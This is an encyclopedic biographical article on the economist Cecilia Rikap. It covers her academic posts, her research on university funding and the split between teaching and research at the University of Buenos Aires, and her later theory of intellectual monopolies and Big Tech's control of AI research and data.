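# Cecilia Rikap: career and path from the economics of universities to the study of AI

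## Her training and the posts she has held

Cecilia Rikap (born 1984) is an Argentine economist and the head of research at the Institute for Innovation and Public Purpose (IIPP), part of University College London (UCL). She argues that a few corporations, above all Amazon, Microsoft and Google, control knowledge and data that many others help to produce, and profit from this control. She calls such a firm an *intellectual monopoly* when its control lasts.

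The website Critical Takes on Corporate Power explained the idea in *Newsletter No 26* (2026) by contrasting Amazon, Google and Microsoft with IBM. It said that a company like IBM used to try to bring knowledge production in-house, whereas these three have gathered start-ups, suppliers, customers and research institutes around themselves. They dominate these smaller organisations without owning them, and draw knowledge from them.

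### Some terms from her field

Rikap's work combines two branches of economics, political economy and the economics of innovation. Political economy studies the economy together with the law, politics and power that shape it. A political economist studying a high price, for example, asks who was able to set it and what rules let them. International political economy, which Rikap taught in London, covers such questions across borders, such as why firms in a few countries own most of the valuable technology while the rest of the world pays to use it. The economics of innovation studies how new products and methods come about, who pays for the research and who gains from it. These are often different people, because knowledge is expensive to produce and cheap to copy.

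In economics, *rent* is income from exclusive control of something scarce, beyond what the owner would earn if others could compete. Suppose a pill costs two dollars to make, including ordinary profit, and a patent lets one company sell it for fifty. Without the patent, rivals would push the price down towards two dollars, so the other forty-eight are rent. The usual defence of patents is that some of this rent pays back years of research, and much of the argument over drug prices is about how much. Rikap writes about *intellectual rents*, which come from exclusive control of knowledge or data. She is also interested in who did the research, which matters to the defence of patents because if a public university did a large part of the work, the company is charging for costs it never bore.

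A *national innovation system* is the set of firms, universities and public bodies whose links shape how a country produces, spreads and uses useful knowledge. The concept helps explain why a country can have good laboratories but gain little from them. If local firms cannot use the results, or never hear of them, the benefit goes elsewhere or is lost. Bengt-Åke Lundvall of Aalborg University in Denmark, who later wrote a book with Rikap, did much to establish the concept.

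The *cloud* is computing power, storage and software that customers rent over the internet from large data centres. A hospital or start-up can use it without buying its own servers. *Big Tech* is the common name for the largest US technology corporations, including Apple and Meta. Rikap's strongest claims concern Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the three that dominate cloud rental. Verso Books calls them "the cloud hegemons" in its summary of her 2026 book, *The Rulers*.

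### Buenos Aires and Paris

Rikap's published biographies usually begin with her doctorate and don't mention a first degree. Her research experience began earlier, in 2007, when she became a research assistant in the School of Economic Sciences at the University of Buenos Aires. She worked there until 2011 on a project, directed by the economist Marta Bekerman, about productive and inclusive strategies for Argentina at national and regional level.

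That year she won a doctoral scholarship from CONICET, Argentina's national research council. It ran until 2016 and supported a PhD in economics at the University of Buenos Aires, where she studied the economics of universities and the ideas of the Argentine economist Pablo Levín. She then held a CONICET postdoctoral fellowship from 2016 to 2017. CONICET funds doctoral students and postdoctoral fellows for fixed terms, and it also employs career researchers, who have permanent posts and work in universities and institutes. Rikap has been both a fellow and a career researcher, which is one reason descriptions of her link with the council are hard to reconcile.

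From September 2015 to March 2016, while still on her doctoral scholarship, Rikap was an invited researcher at the École Normale Supérieure de Cachan, a selective state school for future academics and teachers just south of Paris. Her host was a laboratory for the history of economic and social institutions with ties to the CNRS, the French national research centre, and she returned to the laboratory in 2017. In 2016–2017 she was also an associate researcher at the economics centre of Paris 13, a public university in the city's northern suburbs. These dates overlap almost completely with her Argentine funding, so she seems to have held the French positions as a visitor while living on money from CONICET.

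IFRIS, an institute in the Paris region that supports research on science, innovation and society, funded Rikap's next stay with a postdoctoral fellowship for 2018–2019. She spent it at CEPED, a centre for the study of population and development that belongs jointly to a Paris university and the IRD, France's public research institute for developing countries. (The economics faculty in Buenos Aires has a different research centre with the same initials, so the two are easy to confuse in Argentine biographies.) Rikap now gives 2019 as the fellowship's final year, but in *Scholar Page*, a profile from about 2020 on the site of the network Diversifying and Decolonising Economics, she put the end in early 2020. The gap may be no more than a few weeks.

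After the fellowship, she kept two French affiliations, one with CEPED and one, which she still has, with COSTECH. COSTECH is a laboratory at the Université de Technologie de Compiègne, an engineering university north of Paris, and uses the humanities and social sciences to study technology. Rikap is an associate researcher there, a title French laboratories generally give to outside collaborators whose main job is elsewhere.

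### A group for young scholars

In 2017, between her Argentine and French fellowships, Rikap created the "States and Markets" working group within the Young Scholars Initiative, the Institute for New Economic Thinking's network for students and early-career researchers. The institute is a New York foundation, set up in the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis, that funds economics outside the mainstream. Rikap coordinated the group until 2021 and worked as a consultant to the initiative from 2018 to 2020.

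This was an unusually long commitment for a postdoctoral fellow on short contracts. It outlasted her time at CEPED and continued into the year she moved to London. Her connection with the foundation continued after that. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's profile *Cecilia Rikap* lists two articles she wrote for it, one from October 2022 on Big Tech as a gatekeeper of knowledge and information, and one from June 2024 on competition policy and AI.

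### The return to Argentina

Rikap says she became a tenured researcher at CONICET, Argentina's national research council, in 2020. In her *Scholar Page* profile, she listed CONICET, the University of Buenos Aires and the Universidad Nacional de San Martín, a public university on the edge of the capital. San Martín had recently made her co-director of its centre for the economics of development.

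Her teaching at the time shows that her interests had moved beyond universities. At San Martín she gave a master's course on digital capitalism and development. At the Universidad Nacional de Quilmes, another public university in Greater Buenos Aires, she taught doctoral students about new technologies and the future of labour. She also continued to teach in Argentina after she took a job in Britain. *Cecilia Rikap*, Carleton University's profile of her as co-investigator on one of its projects, described her as a lecturer in London who also taught in Buenos Aires, San Martín and Quilmes.

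### London

From 2021 to 2023, Rikap taught international political economy at City, University of London, a public university, with a focus on science and technology. She started as a lecturer, usually the first permanent post in a British academic career, and left as a senior lecturer. The promotion probably came near the end of her time there, since *Cecilia Rikap* (2022), published by the Journal of Cultural Economy, still listed her as a lecturer that December. She also directed the bachelor's programme in international political economy.

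The Weizenbaum Institute, a Berlin centre for research on digitalisation and society, names Rikap in its profile *Cecilia Rikap, PhD* as a former research fellow in its group "Working with Artificial Intelligence". The appointment dates from these years, but Rikap leaves it out when she lists her past research posts. The profile is undated, but it describes her as a senior lecturer at City, so the text goes back at least to the later part of her time there.

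She was at City until UCL hired her. She gives 2023 as the last year of her City post, so she must have moved that year or around the turn of 2024. Her new employer is the IIPP, and Mazzucato (2025) dates its founding to 2017 and lists herself as founder and director. Mariana Mazzucato is an economist best known for arguing that governments have paid for much more of modern technology than they get credit for, and that they should steer innovation openly. The institute suits Rikap's work on how private firms profit from knowledge that public bodies helped to make, though Mazzucato mainly studies the state and Rikap the corporation.

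Rikap is an associate professor in economics and head of research at UCL. Many British universities treat senior lecturer and associate professor as the same grade, so becoming head of research was probably the bigger change. Her 2026 contributor profile at Tech Policy Press, *Cecilia Rikap*, lists both UCL posts and the two books she published that year. The podcast Tech Won't Save Us also introduced her as an associate professor in the notes to its 30 July 2026 episode, *How Cloud Giants Wield Their Power Against Us All*.

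Some English-language sources call her an "economics professor", though in Britain "professor" normally means the highest academic grade, which is one above hers. *La nueva dependencia digital* (Buitrago, 2026), an article for the Chilean outlet El Ciudadano, calls her "profesora del UCL". This is not really a mistake, because *profesora* can mean a university teacher of any rank.

### Is she still tenured at CONICET?

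The conflict over her Argentine post is harder to settle. Rikap dates her tenured position to 2020–2021 and says she has been associated with the council since then. But she also says she worked there as a tenured researcher for more than five years. The two statements can't both be literally true. Including her 2016–2017 postdoctoral fellowship would not bring the total above five years, and adding her doctoral scholarship would bring it to about a decade.

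Many organisations describe her in the present tense as a "tenure researcher" of CONICET. They include the Institute for New Economic Thinking, her publisher Verso Books, the news site openDemocracy and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, where she spoke in 2025. The London bookshop Housmans also did so when it announced a launch event for *The Rulers* in 2026.

All five use almost the same sentence, including the odd phrase "tenure researcher", and that sentence was already in the profile that the Journal of Cultural Economy published in December 2022. Speakers and authors commonly supply their own biographies, and hosts reuse them for years, so their agreement adds little evidence. The repeated sentence is good evidence that Rikap described herself as tenured in 2022, a year after the end date she now gives, but poor evidence about her position in 2026.

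The most likely explanation is that she took leave. CONICET researchers can keep their posts while they work abroad, so if she joined the permanent staff in 2020 and formally stayed on it through her first years in London, she would have passed five years in 2025. She would then have actually done the job in Argentina in 2020–2021 and held the post on paper for "over five years". This is a guess, though it fits both of her statements and the 2022 profile. Her own current description is the best guide to her present position. In it, she describes herself as an associate researcher at CONICET and puts the tenured post in the past.

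## Differentiated capital and the university: her research in Buenos Aires

Rikap wrote her doctoral thesis under Pablo Levín, who directed the Centre of Studies for Development Planning at the University of Buenos Aires (UBA). In his 1997 book *El capital tecnológico* ("Technological Capital"), Levín argued that firms had split permanently into those that monopolise innovation and those that don't. He called this the *intrinsic differentiation of capital*, "intrinsic" because he thought ordinary competition produced the split without a state licence or a scarce natural resource. Rikap adopted the theory and used it to study universities.

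### How a temporary lead becomes permanent

Rikap makes the argument most clearly in *El capitalismo como sistema de poder*, a 2018 article on Marx. She begins with Marx's account of the extra profit a firm earns when it finds a cheaper way to produce. Suppose a pump costs every maker $100, including ordinary profit, and one firm learns to make the same pump for $80. It can keep selling at $100 and earn an extra $20 per pump until its rivals learn the method. Then the price falls and the extra profit disappears. In Marx's account, any firm could make the next improvement, so no firm stays ahead for long and competition keeps bringing profit rates back together.

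Levín's theory depends on what the firm does with the $20. If the firm spends it on research, it may cut its costs to $65 while the others are still learning to make pumps for $80. Rikap accepts that this second success is partly luck. But each success pays for more attempts, and after enough of them the rest of the industry gives up innovating and only adopts techniques late. Levín called the leaders *enhanced capital* and the followers *reduced* or simple capital. Their profit rates stop converging, because the enhanced firm gains a new advantage before the old one disappears.

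The lead also gives the enhanced firm power over other companies. A pump maker that can't keep up may survive best by working for the leader, which offers it a contract it can only accept or refuse. The enhanced firm then plans the smaller one's production, though the two are formally independent. It decides what the smaller firm will make, how much and by what technique, and it can also set quality standards, credit terms and exclusivity clauses.

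This gives the enhanced firm a second source of profit. It pays its suppliers less than their goods are worth and charges its customers more than its own goods are worth, with "worth" meaning, as in Marx, the labour needed to reproduce the goods. Levín thought the total profit in society stayed the same and the enhanced firms took a larger part of it. The theory also offers an explanation of outsourcing. Marx's capitalist had to build or buy a bigger factory to control more production, whereas an enhanced firm can control factories it doesn't own and leave much of the investment and risk to their owners.

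Rikap explains how a lead could last, but doesn't show how often one does. The Marxist economist Anwar Shaikh, whom she discusses at length, thinks that new techniques still spread and that newcomers often introduce them. She answers that nothing in the logic of competition means that a lead must fade. That's true, but it doesn't follow that a lead will last, and she has no data of her own on the point. She does cite a study of software by Michael Noel and Mark Schankerman, who found that when a firm patents, its technological rivals cut their research spending and patent less. She also cites Ugo Pagano, an economist who was already writing about intellectual monopoly.

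### If knowledge is easy to copy

Rikap (2015), in *¿Escisión entre la Enseñanza y la Investigación?* ("A Split between Teaching and Research?"), compared Levín with the *cognitive capitalism* school, which expected almost the opposite. Its members include Yann Moulier Boutang and Antonella Corsani. Moulier Boutang describes a third stage of capitalism, after a commercial and an industrial one, in which firms mainly accumulate knowledge. Corsani and her co-authors held that knowledge spreads by imitation and gets cheaper to duplicate, so a firm can keep the gains to itself only with outside help such as patents or copyright. They thought the monopoly of knowledge was nearing its end.

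Rikap replied that a firm that copies a technique doesn't keep the gains. If a supplier cuts its costs by adopting a new method, the enhanced firm that buys from it can lower the price it pays. She made a similar point about freelance developers, whom Corsani saw as a new kind of worker beyond the wage relation. Rikap argued that a freelancer's discovery is of little use until an enhanced firm builds it into a product, and that the freelancer carries the risk until then.

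This answer is good when the imitator depends on the innovator as a buyer or supplier. It is weaker when a rival copies the method and sells to the public independently, because the theory then has to rely on the leader's speed.

The 2015 article also treats Lundvall's approach, national innovation systems, as a rival to Levín's theory. Rikap gave the concept only a short paragraph, but she clearly objected to related models that assume university, company and state are equal partners, because she thought they stood in a hierarchy with enhanced capital at the top. Two years earlier, in *Transferencia tecnológica de la Universidad al Sector Productivo en Argentina*, written for a conference in Buenos Aires, Rikap (2013) had named one of her own models the "University of the National Innovation System". A university of this type did mostly applied research for companies and the state, partly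 to make up for shrinking public budgets. By 2015 she had replaced this model with one that takes its name from Levín's theory.

### The University of Technological Capital

Levín's scheme has a third kind of firm, the *technological capital* firm, which produces all or part of an innovation for an enhanced firm and loses the profit to that firm. Technological capital firms belong to "innovation circuits", chains of laboratories, public bodies and companies that take an innovation from basic research to use in industry. The enhanced firm plans the circuit and is the only member that needs to know the whole of it. Rikap placed universities in these circuits too.

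Rikap calls her "University of Technological Capital" an analytical fiction, a simplified type to compare with real institutions. She contrasts it with the self-governing university that Wilhelm von Humboldt planned for Berlin in 1810, where professors were to pursue knowledge for its own sake, teach from their own research and involve students in it. In Rikap's model, research serves innovation. A company orders a result, the university delivers it, and the researchers may never learn the purpose of the whole project. Teaching and research become separate jobs. Autonomy comes to mean freedom to raise money, and funders then influence what the university studies.

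### What she found at the University of Buenos Aires

Rikap tested one feature of the model, the split between teaching and research. The 2015 article came out of her thesis, then in progress, and draws mainly on the national yearbooks of university statistics and UBA's 2011 staff census. UBA has three main kinds of teaching post. "Exclusive" and "semi-exclusive" posts include time for research, while part-time "simple" posts do not require research. She used the share of posts with research time as a rough measure of how far teaching and research still went together.

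| University of Buenos Aires | 1994 | 2001 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid teaching posts | 22,084 | 22,419 | 29,421 |
| Posts with research time | 5,229 | 5,138 | 5,432 |
| Their share of all paid posts | 24% | 23% | 18% |
| Students | 179,550 | 315,219 | 305,066 |

Across all of Argentina's national universities, the share of teacher-researchers fell much less, from 34% to 32%. Rikap ends the article by saying that UBA had 25% fewer teacher-researchers in 2010 than in 1994, but 25% is the relative fall in their share, from 24% to 18%. The number of posts with research time rose by about 200.

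The yearbooks leave out unpaid posts, although 6,624 of UBA's 28,232 teaching staff were unpaid in the 2011 census. When Rikap included them, only 15.8% of teachers had a post with research time. About 14% drew more than three-quarters of their income from the university, so teaching there was a sideline for most of the others.

But contracts don't reliably show who does research. In the same census, 8,116 teachers, or 37.6% of paid staff, said they took part in accredited or funded research projects, almost twice as many as held research posts. Some of them worked on projects outside UBA, or had their main project approved by another body such as CONICET. Rikap doubted that everyone who did research at UBA worked on the subject they taught, but she assumed they did to avoid biasing the figures in favour of her hypothesis.

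She also calculated the number of published papers per teacher, which for 2009–2013 was 0.59 at UBA, against 8.92 at the University of São Paulo and 0.81 at Mexico's national university. She writes that three of the next four Argentine universities in the ranking did better than UBA, but in her table only two did, La Plata and Mar del Plata. The ratio adds little to what the contracts had already shown, because a university with thousands of part-time teachers will have few papers per teacher even if its researchers are excellent.

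UBA's papers rose from 9,741 in 2003–2008 to 13,313 in 2009–2013, while the share of staff who had published in a journal in the previous five years fell from 45.8% in the 2004 census to 41.3% in 2011. Rikap concludes that a shrinking part of the staff was producing more of the research. This comparison over time is probably her best evidence for the split.

Overall, she found UBA consistent with her model on this one feature. She called the results preliminary, said they could not show a growing separation, and proposed in-depth interviews with teacher-researchers as the next step.

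### Other explanations

Rikap concedes that a staff made up mostly of non-researchers also fits the older Napoleonic model, in which universities taught and academies did the research, since UBA trained lawyers, doctors and other professionals long before it took research seriously. But she argues that UBA has a research tradition too. Its statute commits it to the unity of teaching and research, and in its "golden age" the number of full-time professors rose from 9 in 1958 to 700 in 1966. She adds that senior researchers remembered a time when every teaching post involved some research.

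The professional tradition can explain why the share of research posts was low in 1994, but not why it fell afterwards. The table shows that between 1994 and 2001 student numbers rose by 76% and teaching posts by 2%, while the research share hardly changed. Nearly all of the fall came after 2001, when enrolment had levelled off and the university added 7,000 posts, about 96% of them without research time. The university seems to have been making up for a shortage of teachers as cheaply as it could. Rikap's notes cite an estimate that fits this explanation, which is that public funding per student in 1990 was 17% of its 1970 level.

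Politics had also pushed research out of the universities. The dictatorship that took power in 1976 moved large sums from university budgets to CONICET and loosened its ties with the universities. When democracy returned, UBA filled 15,000 posts, most of them simple ones. These changes can be explained without a theory of enhanced capital, though Rikap could reply that governments everywhere were adapting universities to the same economic pressures. To show that, she would need evidence about companies, but the 2015 tables cover only teachers, posts, students and papers. They can show that teaching and research were separating at UBA, but not that enhanced firms were planning either of them.

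### A free university in the market

Her later articles dealt more directly with money. Rikap (2017), in *The corporization of a public university with free undergraduate education*, argued that UBA had become a "market university" even though its undergraduates pay nothing. She suspected that economists had overlooked this change because teaching was free. She thought the change affected what the university taught and studied, and encouraged researchers to sell technical assistance and other routine services, leaving them less time for original work.

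UBA could raise its own funds from the late 1980s, and a law that took effect in 1992 let CONICET researchers take consultancy pay on top of their salaries. Before that, such work either broke the rules or earned the researchers nothing personally, and companies usually paid in equipment or materials. These changes in government policy could therefore explain much of the new trade in services without any plan by the buyers.

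In *The Meanings of University’s Autonomy in Western History*, published in December of the same year, Rikap (2017) divided market universities into three types, one for each of Levín's kinds of firm. A *Single Purpose University* mainly sells teaching. A *Technological University* sells research but loses the profit to the companies it works with. An *Enhanced University* sells research, keeps a significant part of the profit and organises its own innovation circuits.

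She now classed UBA as a Single Purpose University. In 2012, training agreements brought in 37% of the income UBA raised itself, tuition and fees 25.7%, hospital fees 14.6%, and technology transfer only 3.8%. Companies took part in 1.9% of the articles that UBA published jointly with other organisations between 2009 and 2012. The research faculties had mostly refused to work with industry or had sold it routine help, while the teaching faculties led the move into the market.

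These are shares of the money UBA raised itself, not of its whole budget, so they show what it sold but not how much it depended on selling. Still, they change the 2015 account. If companies had little to do with UBA's research, their demand probably didn't cause the split between research and teaching. The new type fits UBA better than the University of Technological Capital did, but it puts the university outside the innovation circuits that made Levín's theory interesting for universities.

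Her example of a Technological University is the National University of Singapore, which the government had spent large public budgets building up from a teaching institution. The university shared patents with partner companies, which could use them free of charge and keep all the profit. Other companies had little reason to buy a licence for an invention that a competitor already used for free, so the university earned almost nothing from the patents it co-owned.

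Rikap's example of the Enhanced University is Harvard, particularly its medical school. Harvard insists on sole ownership of research results even when a company has paid for much of the work, and it has the largest endowment of any university. The contrast with Singapore is the most persuasive part of the typology because readers can check who owns the patent and who may use it for free. Still, Rikap gives only one example of each type, and she offers them only as possible illustrations.

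She did not think Harvard's money made its scholars free, because in an Enhanced University, she argued, senior managers choose the research priorities and have to please outside funders to stay ahead. Any research that a Single Purpose University still does may be freer, since enhanced firms take less interest in it. She also expected such a university to have more room to govern itself, though in another article that year, *University's Autonomy as Self-Government* (Rikap, 2017), she asked whether UBA's own self-government faced a crisis of representativeness.

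## Intellectual monopoly and the turn to AI: France, Lundvall and City

After 2017, Rikap shifted from studying universities to studying the corporations that use their research, and "intellectual monopoly" gradually replaced Levín's "enhanced capital" as her main term. She began this work in Paris, continued it in Buenos Aires, and had published two books on it by the end of her first year at City.

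### What makes a firm an intellectual monopoly

In *Amazon* (2022), first published online in June 2020, Rikap defined intellectual monopolies as leading global companies that earn a significant share of their profits from intellectual rents. These rents come from intangible assets that the company can stop others from using, such as software, databases, patents, brands and know-how. Rivals keep looking for ways around these assets, so the company has to keep innovating to stay ahead.

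A patent gives its owner a monopoly too, but only over one invention and for a limited time, usually twenty years. An intellectual monopoly may own thousands of patents, along with trade secrets, data and experience, so it can survive the loss of any one patent.

Intellectual monopoly is different from market share, which measures sales. A town's only cement works may sell all the cement there without knowing anything that other cement makers don't. Rikap uses the word "monopoly" rather loosely, since she calls Roche, Novartis and Pfizer intellectual monopolies even though they compete with one another. Her definition also doesn't specify how large a "significant" share of profits is, so it's easier to name clear cases than to say where the category ends.

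Levín's enhanced capital is much closer to what Rikap means by an intellectual monopoly, but an enhanced firm plans the production of others. Rikap describes an earlier stage, at which a company already counts as an intellectual monopoly without controlling anyone. It has one great success, follows it with others from its own laboratories, and collects the rents. Later, when other firms have fallen too far behind to take the results, it can outsource parts of its research at little risk. It then plans the work of others and keeps most of the gains, which Rikap calls *predation*, a term she takes from the economist Thorstein Veblen.

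The term "intellectual monopoly" predates Rikap, though some accounts credit her with coining it. The economists Michele Boldrin and David Levine used it in their 2008 book *Against Intellectual Monopoly*, which attacked patents and copyright. For them, it meant the owner's legal power to control how other people use an idea. In 2014 Ugo Pagano wrote of "intellectual monopoly capitalism", an economy in which large companies accumulate such rights.

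Cédric Durand and William Milberg widened the idea in *Intellectual monopoly in global value chains* (2020). A *global value chain* is the firms in different countries that together make a product, usually under the direction of one lead firm. Durand and Milberg treated legal rights as only one of four sources of rent. A lead firm could also profit from knowing how the whole chain fits together, from reusing a design or program, which costs far less than building another factory, and from gathering data that helps it innovate.

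Rikap built on this work and credited it. Her main addition was an account of the research network. She argued that a leading firm also profits from knowing what each laboratory is good at, letting outsiders do parts of the research, and keeping the resulting assets.

### Apple, the drug companies and Singapore

Her first corporate case was Apple. In *Innovation as economic power in Global Value Chains*, Rikap (2018) applied Levín's argument to a supply chain, suggesting that monopolised innovation could be a self-reinforcing source of power for a lead firm. Economists often attributed this power to barriers to entry, but she argued that such barriers are porous.

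The article came out in the French journal *Revue d'économie industrielle*. In the same issue, *Étudier les chaînes globales de valeur comme une forme d’organisation industrielle* (Durand, Flacher and Frigant, 2018) traced the history of the value-chain concept. David Flacher, an economist at the Université de Technologie de Compiègne, soon became Rikap's co-author.

In *Asymmetric Power of the Core* (2019), Rikap then studied Roche, Novartis and Pfizer. She compared the institutions that co-wrote each company's scientific papers with those that co-owned its patents. The drug companies worked with one another mainly on general-purpose research that all of them could use. They outsourced other stages to less powerful institutions, which contributed to the innovations but didn't co-own the patents.

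Rikap had already written about Singapore's national university. *Who collects intellectual rents from knowledge and innovation hubs?* (Rikap and Flacher, 2020) examined the same problem for the country as a whole. The government planned to build world-class universities and use them to help local firms catch up. The universities did catch up, but foreign companies, particularly multinationals, took most of the intellectual rents.

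### Amazon's papers and patents

For the Amazon study, Rikap collected all the scientific papers that Amazon and its subsidiaries had published up to 2018, and the patents they had received from 1996 to February 2018. Amazon had written papers with almost 600 other organisations, three-quarters of them in the last five years of the period. But it shared only 13 of its 10,243 patents with other companies, including Oracle and Samsung.

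About a third of the patents did have individuals as co-owners. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, was named on 68 of them. Rikap looked up the twelve other people named on 40 or more, and all had worked for Amazon or for firms it had bought. She concluded that Amazon was collecting rents from knowledge that its research partners had helped produce.

In December 2020, Rikap and Lundvall (2020), in *Big Tech, knowledge predation and the implications for development*, published the same comparison for three companies.

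| Company | Papers up to 2019 | Share co-authored | Patents and applications up to 2017 | Share co-owned with other organisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 824 | 87.3% | 10,063 | 0.1% |
| Microsoft | 17,405 | 78.3% | 76,109 | 0.2% |
| Google | 6,447 | 82.3% | 25,538 | 0.3% |

The two halves of the table don't describe the same research, and nobody matched individual papers with patents. Most of the patents probably have nothing to do with the papers. Amazon had 719 co-authored papers, so even if each had led to a patent, those patents would make up only about 7% of its portfolio.

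The table also lacks a comparison with ordinary firms. Companies rarely like to share patents, partly because in the United States each co-owner can normally use and license the invention without asking or paying the other, so a very low rate of co-ownership may be standard. The partners may also have received money, a licence or patents of their own, which only the contracts would show. Rikap warned in a note that many innovations never become patents, and that one patent can earn a fortune while a thousand earn nothing.

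Control is even harder to infer from such data. Rikap's map of Amazon's closest partners links Korea University to Amazon through the University of Maryland. The map shows how one collaboration can give a company access to another group of researchers, but it doesn't show who chose the research question.

Rikap and Lundvall cite stronger evidence from interviews by the journalist Gabriel Popkin. He found that tech companies usually invited proposals once a year and gave small grants. Amazon had funded 49 of more than 800 applications in its latest round. The companies avoided discussing new products with the researchers they funded and gave them no access to internal data. This is reasonable evidence that the companies chose among projects and knew more than the researchers about how the results would eventually be used, though the researchers had proposed the projects.

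Another difficulty with Amazon was that it reported low profits or losses for years, while an intellectual monopoly that earns rents should be very profitable. Rikap answered that accountants deduct research spending as a cost, although it builds assets for the future. When she added the spending back, Amazon's profit margin was positive in every year from 2002 to 2018. She probably overcorrected, because the spending category she used included most of the cost of running Amazon's cloud business, and her calculation deducted nothing for research that loses its value over time.

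### The first book

*Capitalism, Power and Innovation* (2021) developed the theory at book length and examined how unequally firms, universities and states share the proceeds of the knowledge they help produce.

In *Technological cooperation and competition among big pharmaceuticals*, the book's chapter on drug companies, Rikap returned to Roche, Novartis and Pfizer with data for 2008 to 2017 and added the funding acknowledged in the companies' papers. The US National Institutes of Health and other public agencies in rich countries were among the main funders, so the public had paid for part of the research.

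The book made the shortlist for a British prize in international political economy in 2022. The next year it won the Joan Robinson Prize from the European Association for Evolutionary Political Economy, a society for economists who mostly work outside the mainstream.

### Working with Lundvall

Before working with Bengt-Åke Lundvall, Rikap treated his approach as a rival to Levín's theory. Lundvall had argued in the 1980s that innovation comes largely from producers and users learning from each other, as when a machine maker improves its product after hearing from the factories that use it. By 2018, he and his colleagues were themselves saying that research on innovation systems had neglected unequal power.

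In the preface to *The Digital Innovation Race*, Rikap and Lundvall (2021) wrote that their collaboration had begun almost two years earlier with "a meeting in cyberspace". That puts it around the end of 2019, before Rikap moved to London. They described Lundvall as a senior European man who worked on the economics and management of innovation, and Rikap as a young Latin American woman who worked on corporate power. Their collaboration combined his account of how organisations learn from one another with her question of who keeps the results.

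Their main joint concept is the *corporate innovation system*. Ove Granstrand, a Swedish scholar of innovation, introduced the term in 2000 for everything that affects how well a corporation or group of companies innovates, including outside bodies such as universities. Rikap and Lundvall limited it to systems that form around a single firm and added that this firm dominates the other participants. They used the term *knowledge predation* for the firm's capture of knowledge that the whole system creates.

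The smallest unit of the system is Levín's innovation circuit, which produces a single innovation. Partners that work with a firm on several projects in the same technology form an innovation network. All of a firm's networks and its own laboratories make up its corporate innovation system.

### How Google's system works

Google does research in-house, but it also buys companies, works with universities and invites outsiders to improve its software. It bought the AI company DeepMind in 2014, and by May 2018 it had bought 18 AI companies, more than any other firm. Up to 2019, it had co-written papers with almost 2,400 organisations. The University of California and Stanford were its most frequent co-authors from 2014 on. Google shared three patents with Stanford and none with any other university.

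Google also released TensorFlow, its machine learning library, as *open-source software*, which anyone may use and change. By October 2018, 9,300 developers were taking part in the project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Google had 5,500 of its own developers registered there across all its projects. Outside developers could find faults and suggest improvements without being on Google's payroll. Many worked for companies that might later rent Google's cloud, and if Google bought a start-up that had built its product with TensorFlow, the company would be easier to absorb.

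Google's competitors could use TensorFlow too. Rikap and Lundvall accepted that open-source code is useful to anyone, but they argued that it makes money only as part of a larger system, and that the big companies keep the rest of their systems private. This is a good explanation of why Google would give software away. "Predation" still seems a harsh word, since Google had paid to develop the library and the outside developers could use it too.

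### Why AI became the central case

Machine learning suited the theory unusually well. A program that learns from examples can improve as people use it, because their searches, purchases and corrections supply more examples. A better service attracts more users, who supply more data. Google's search engine, which had about 90% of the market, was an obvious case. Rikap and Lundvall stressed that to gain this advantage a company needed both the data and the ability to bring them together, process them and turn the results into new products.

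They also drew on the economists Iain Cockburn, Rebecca Henderson and Scott Stern, who had described machine learning as a new method of invention. An algorithm that picks out promising combinations of existing knowledge can help a chemist or a drug developer as well as a software company. A firm that led in AI could therefore gain a role in the research of many other industries, which Apple had never gained by controlling its suppliers.

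Rikap had already seen the change in Amazon's patents. The number of patents with "data" among their most frequent terms rose from an average of 2.2 a year between 1998 and 2007 to 312 in 2017. Part of that rise reflects the steep growth in Amazon's patenting as a whole, but the content also changed. The early patents were mostly about searching for products and recommending them, while the later ones included machine learning and data storage.

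The companies got data from users and customers, and research from outside co-authors, developers and start-ups. This let Rikap apply her older work on universities to the digital economy. In *The Digital Innovation Race*, Rikap and Lundvall noted that tech companies were investing in methods that reuse data or need less of it, because new rules might restrict the supply. If those methods worked well enough, exclusive access to data would matter less, and the part of the argument about data would be weaker.

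### Partners who gain and choose to join

Many of these partners seem to benefit, and nobody forces them to take part. App developers usually own what they make and keep part of the revenue. Academics get grants and interesting problems to work on. The management scholars Gianni Lorenzoni and Charles Baden-Fuller argued in 1995 that networks guided by one firm grow faster and bring greater benefits to all their members.

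Even Singapore, where Rikap and Flacher found foreign companies taking most of the rents, offers some support for this view. According to a National University of Singapore summary of his work, the economist Albert Hu found that knowledge flowed from multinationals to local inventors. The companies' laboratories in Singapore also gave these inventors access to research done elsewhere. Hu considered the country exceptional. The two findings are compatible, because local people can learn a great deal while foreign firms keep the profits, but counting only rents leaves out part of what partners receive.

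Rikap and Lundvall replied that the gains may not match what each member contributes. In the Amazon article, Rikap also questioned how much choice the partners have. Independent sellers accounted for 58% of the units sold on Amazon in 2018, and she thought they accepted its fees and conditions because the marketplace was so large that staying out would be worse.

She took her best example from the legal scholar Lina Khan. Amazon used its size to get discounts of up to 70% from delivery companies, which then raised their fees for other customers. Amazon later sold storage and delivery to the online shops facing those higher fees. A shop could freely choose to buy the service and still be worse off than before, because Amazon had helped make the alternative more expensive.

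This answer is less convincing for the leading universities. The University of California was the most frequent co-author of all three companies, and MIT, Carnegie Mellon and the University of Washington were among the top ten for each. A university with three such partners can turn one of them down. Rikap could say that all three offer similar terms, but she would need the contracts to show it. She and Lundvall left the matter open for companies in poorer countries, asking when taking part in a corporate innovation system could help development.

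### China and the innovation race

Chinese companies had become serious competitors in AI, although latecomers should find it almost impossible to catch up if leading firms keep pulling ahead. In *China's catching-up in artificial intelligence seen as a co-evolution*, Lundvall and Rikap (2022) took their approach from Christopher Freeman, a British economist who had studied Japan's rise in the 1980s. Freeman thought that radical new technologies gave countries a chance to overtake the leader, and he expected big companies to become more important as leaders of networks. Lundvall and Rikap attributed China's progress to its national innovation system developing together with the corporate systems of Alibaba and Tencent.

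In their 2020 article, Rikap and Lundvall had already noted that China kept US tech companies out of much of its market, and away from its data, while it built up its own companies. This limits what Levín's theory can explain. Competition alone may not close the gap, but a state can help close it if it plans for the long term and has a big enough market. Rikap and Lundvall wondered whether India could copy parts of this strategy, and thought that Europe, Latin America and Africa would need much closer cooperation between countries. They described the new Chinese giants as intellectual monopolies too, so they didn't see China's success as an escape from such monopolies.

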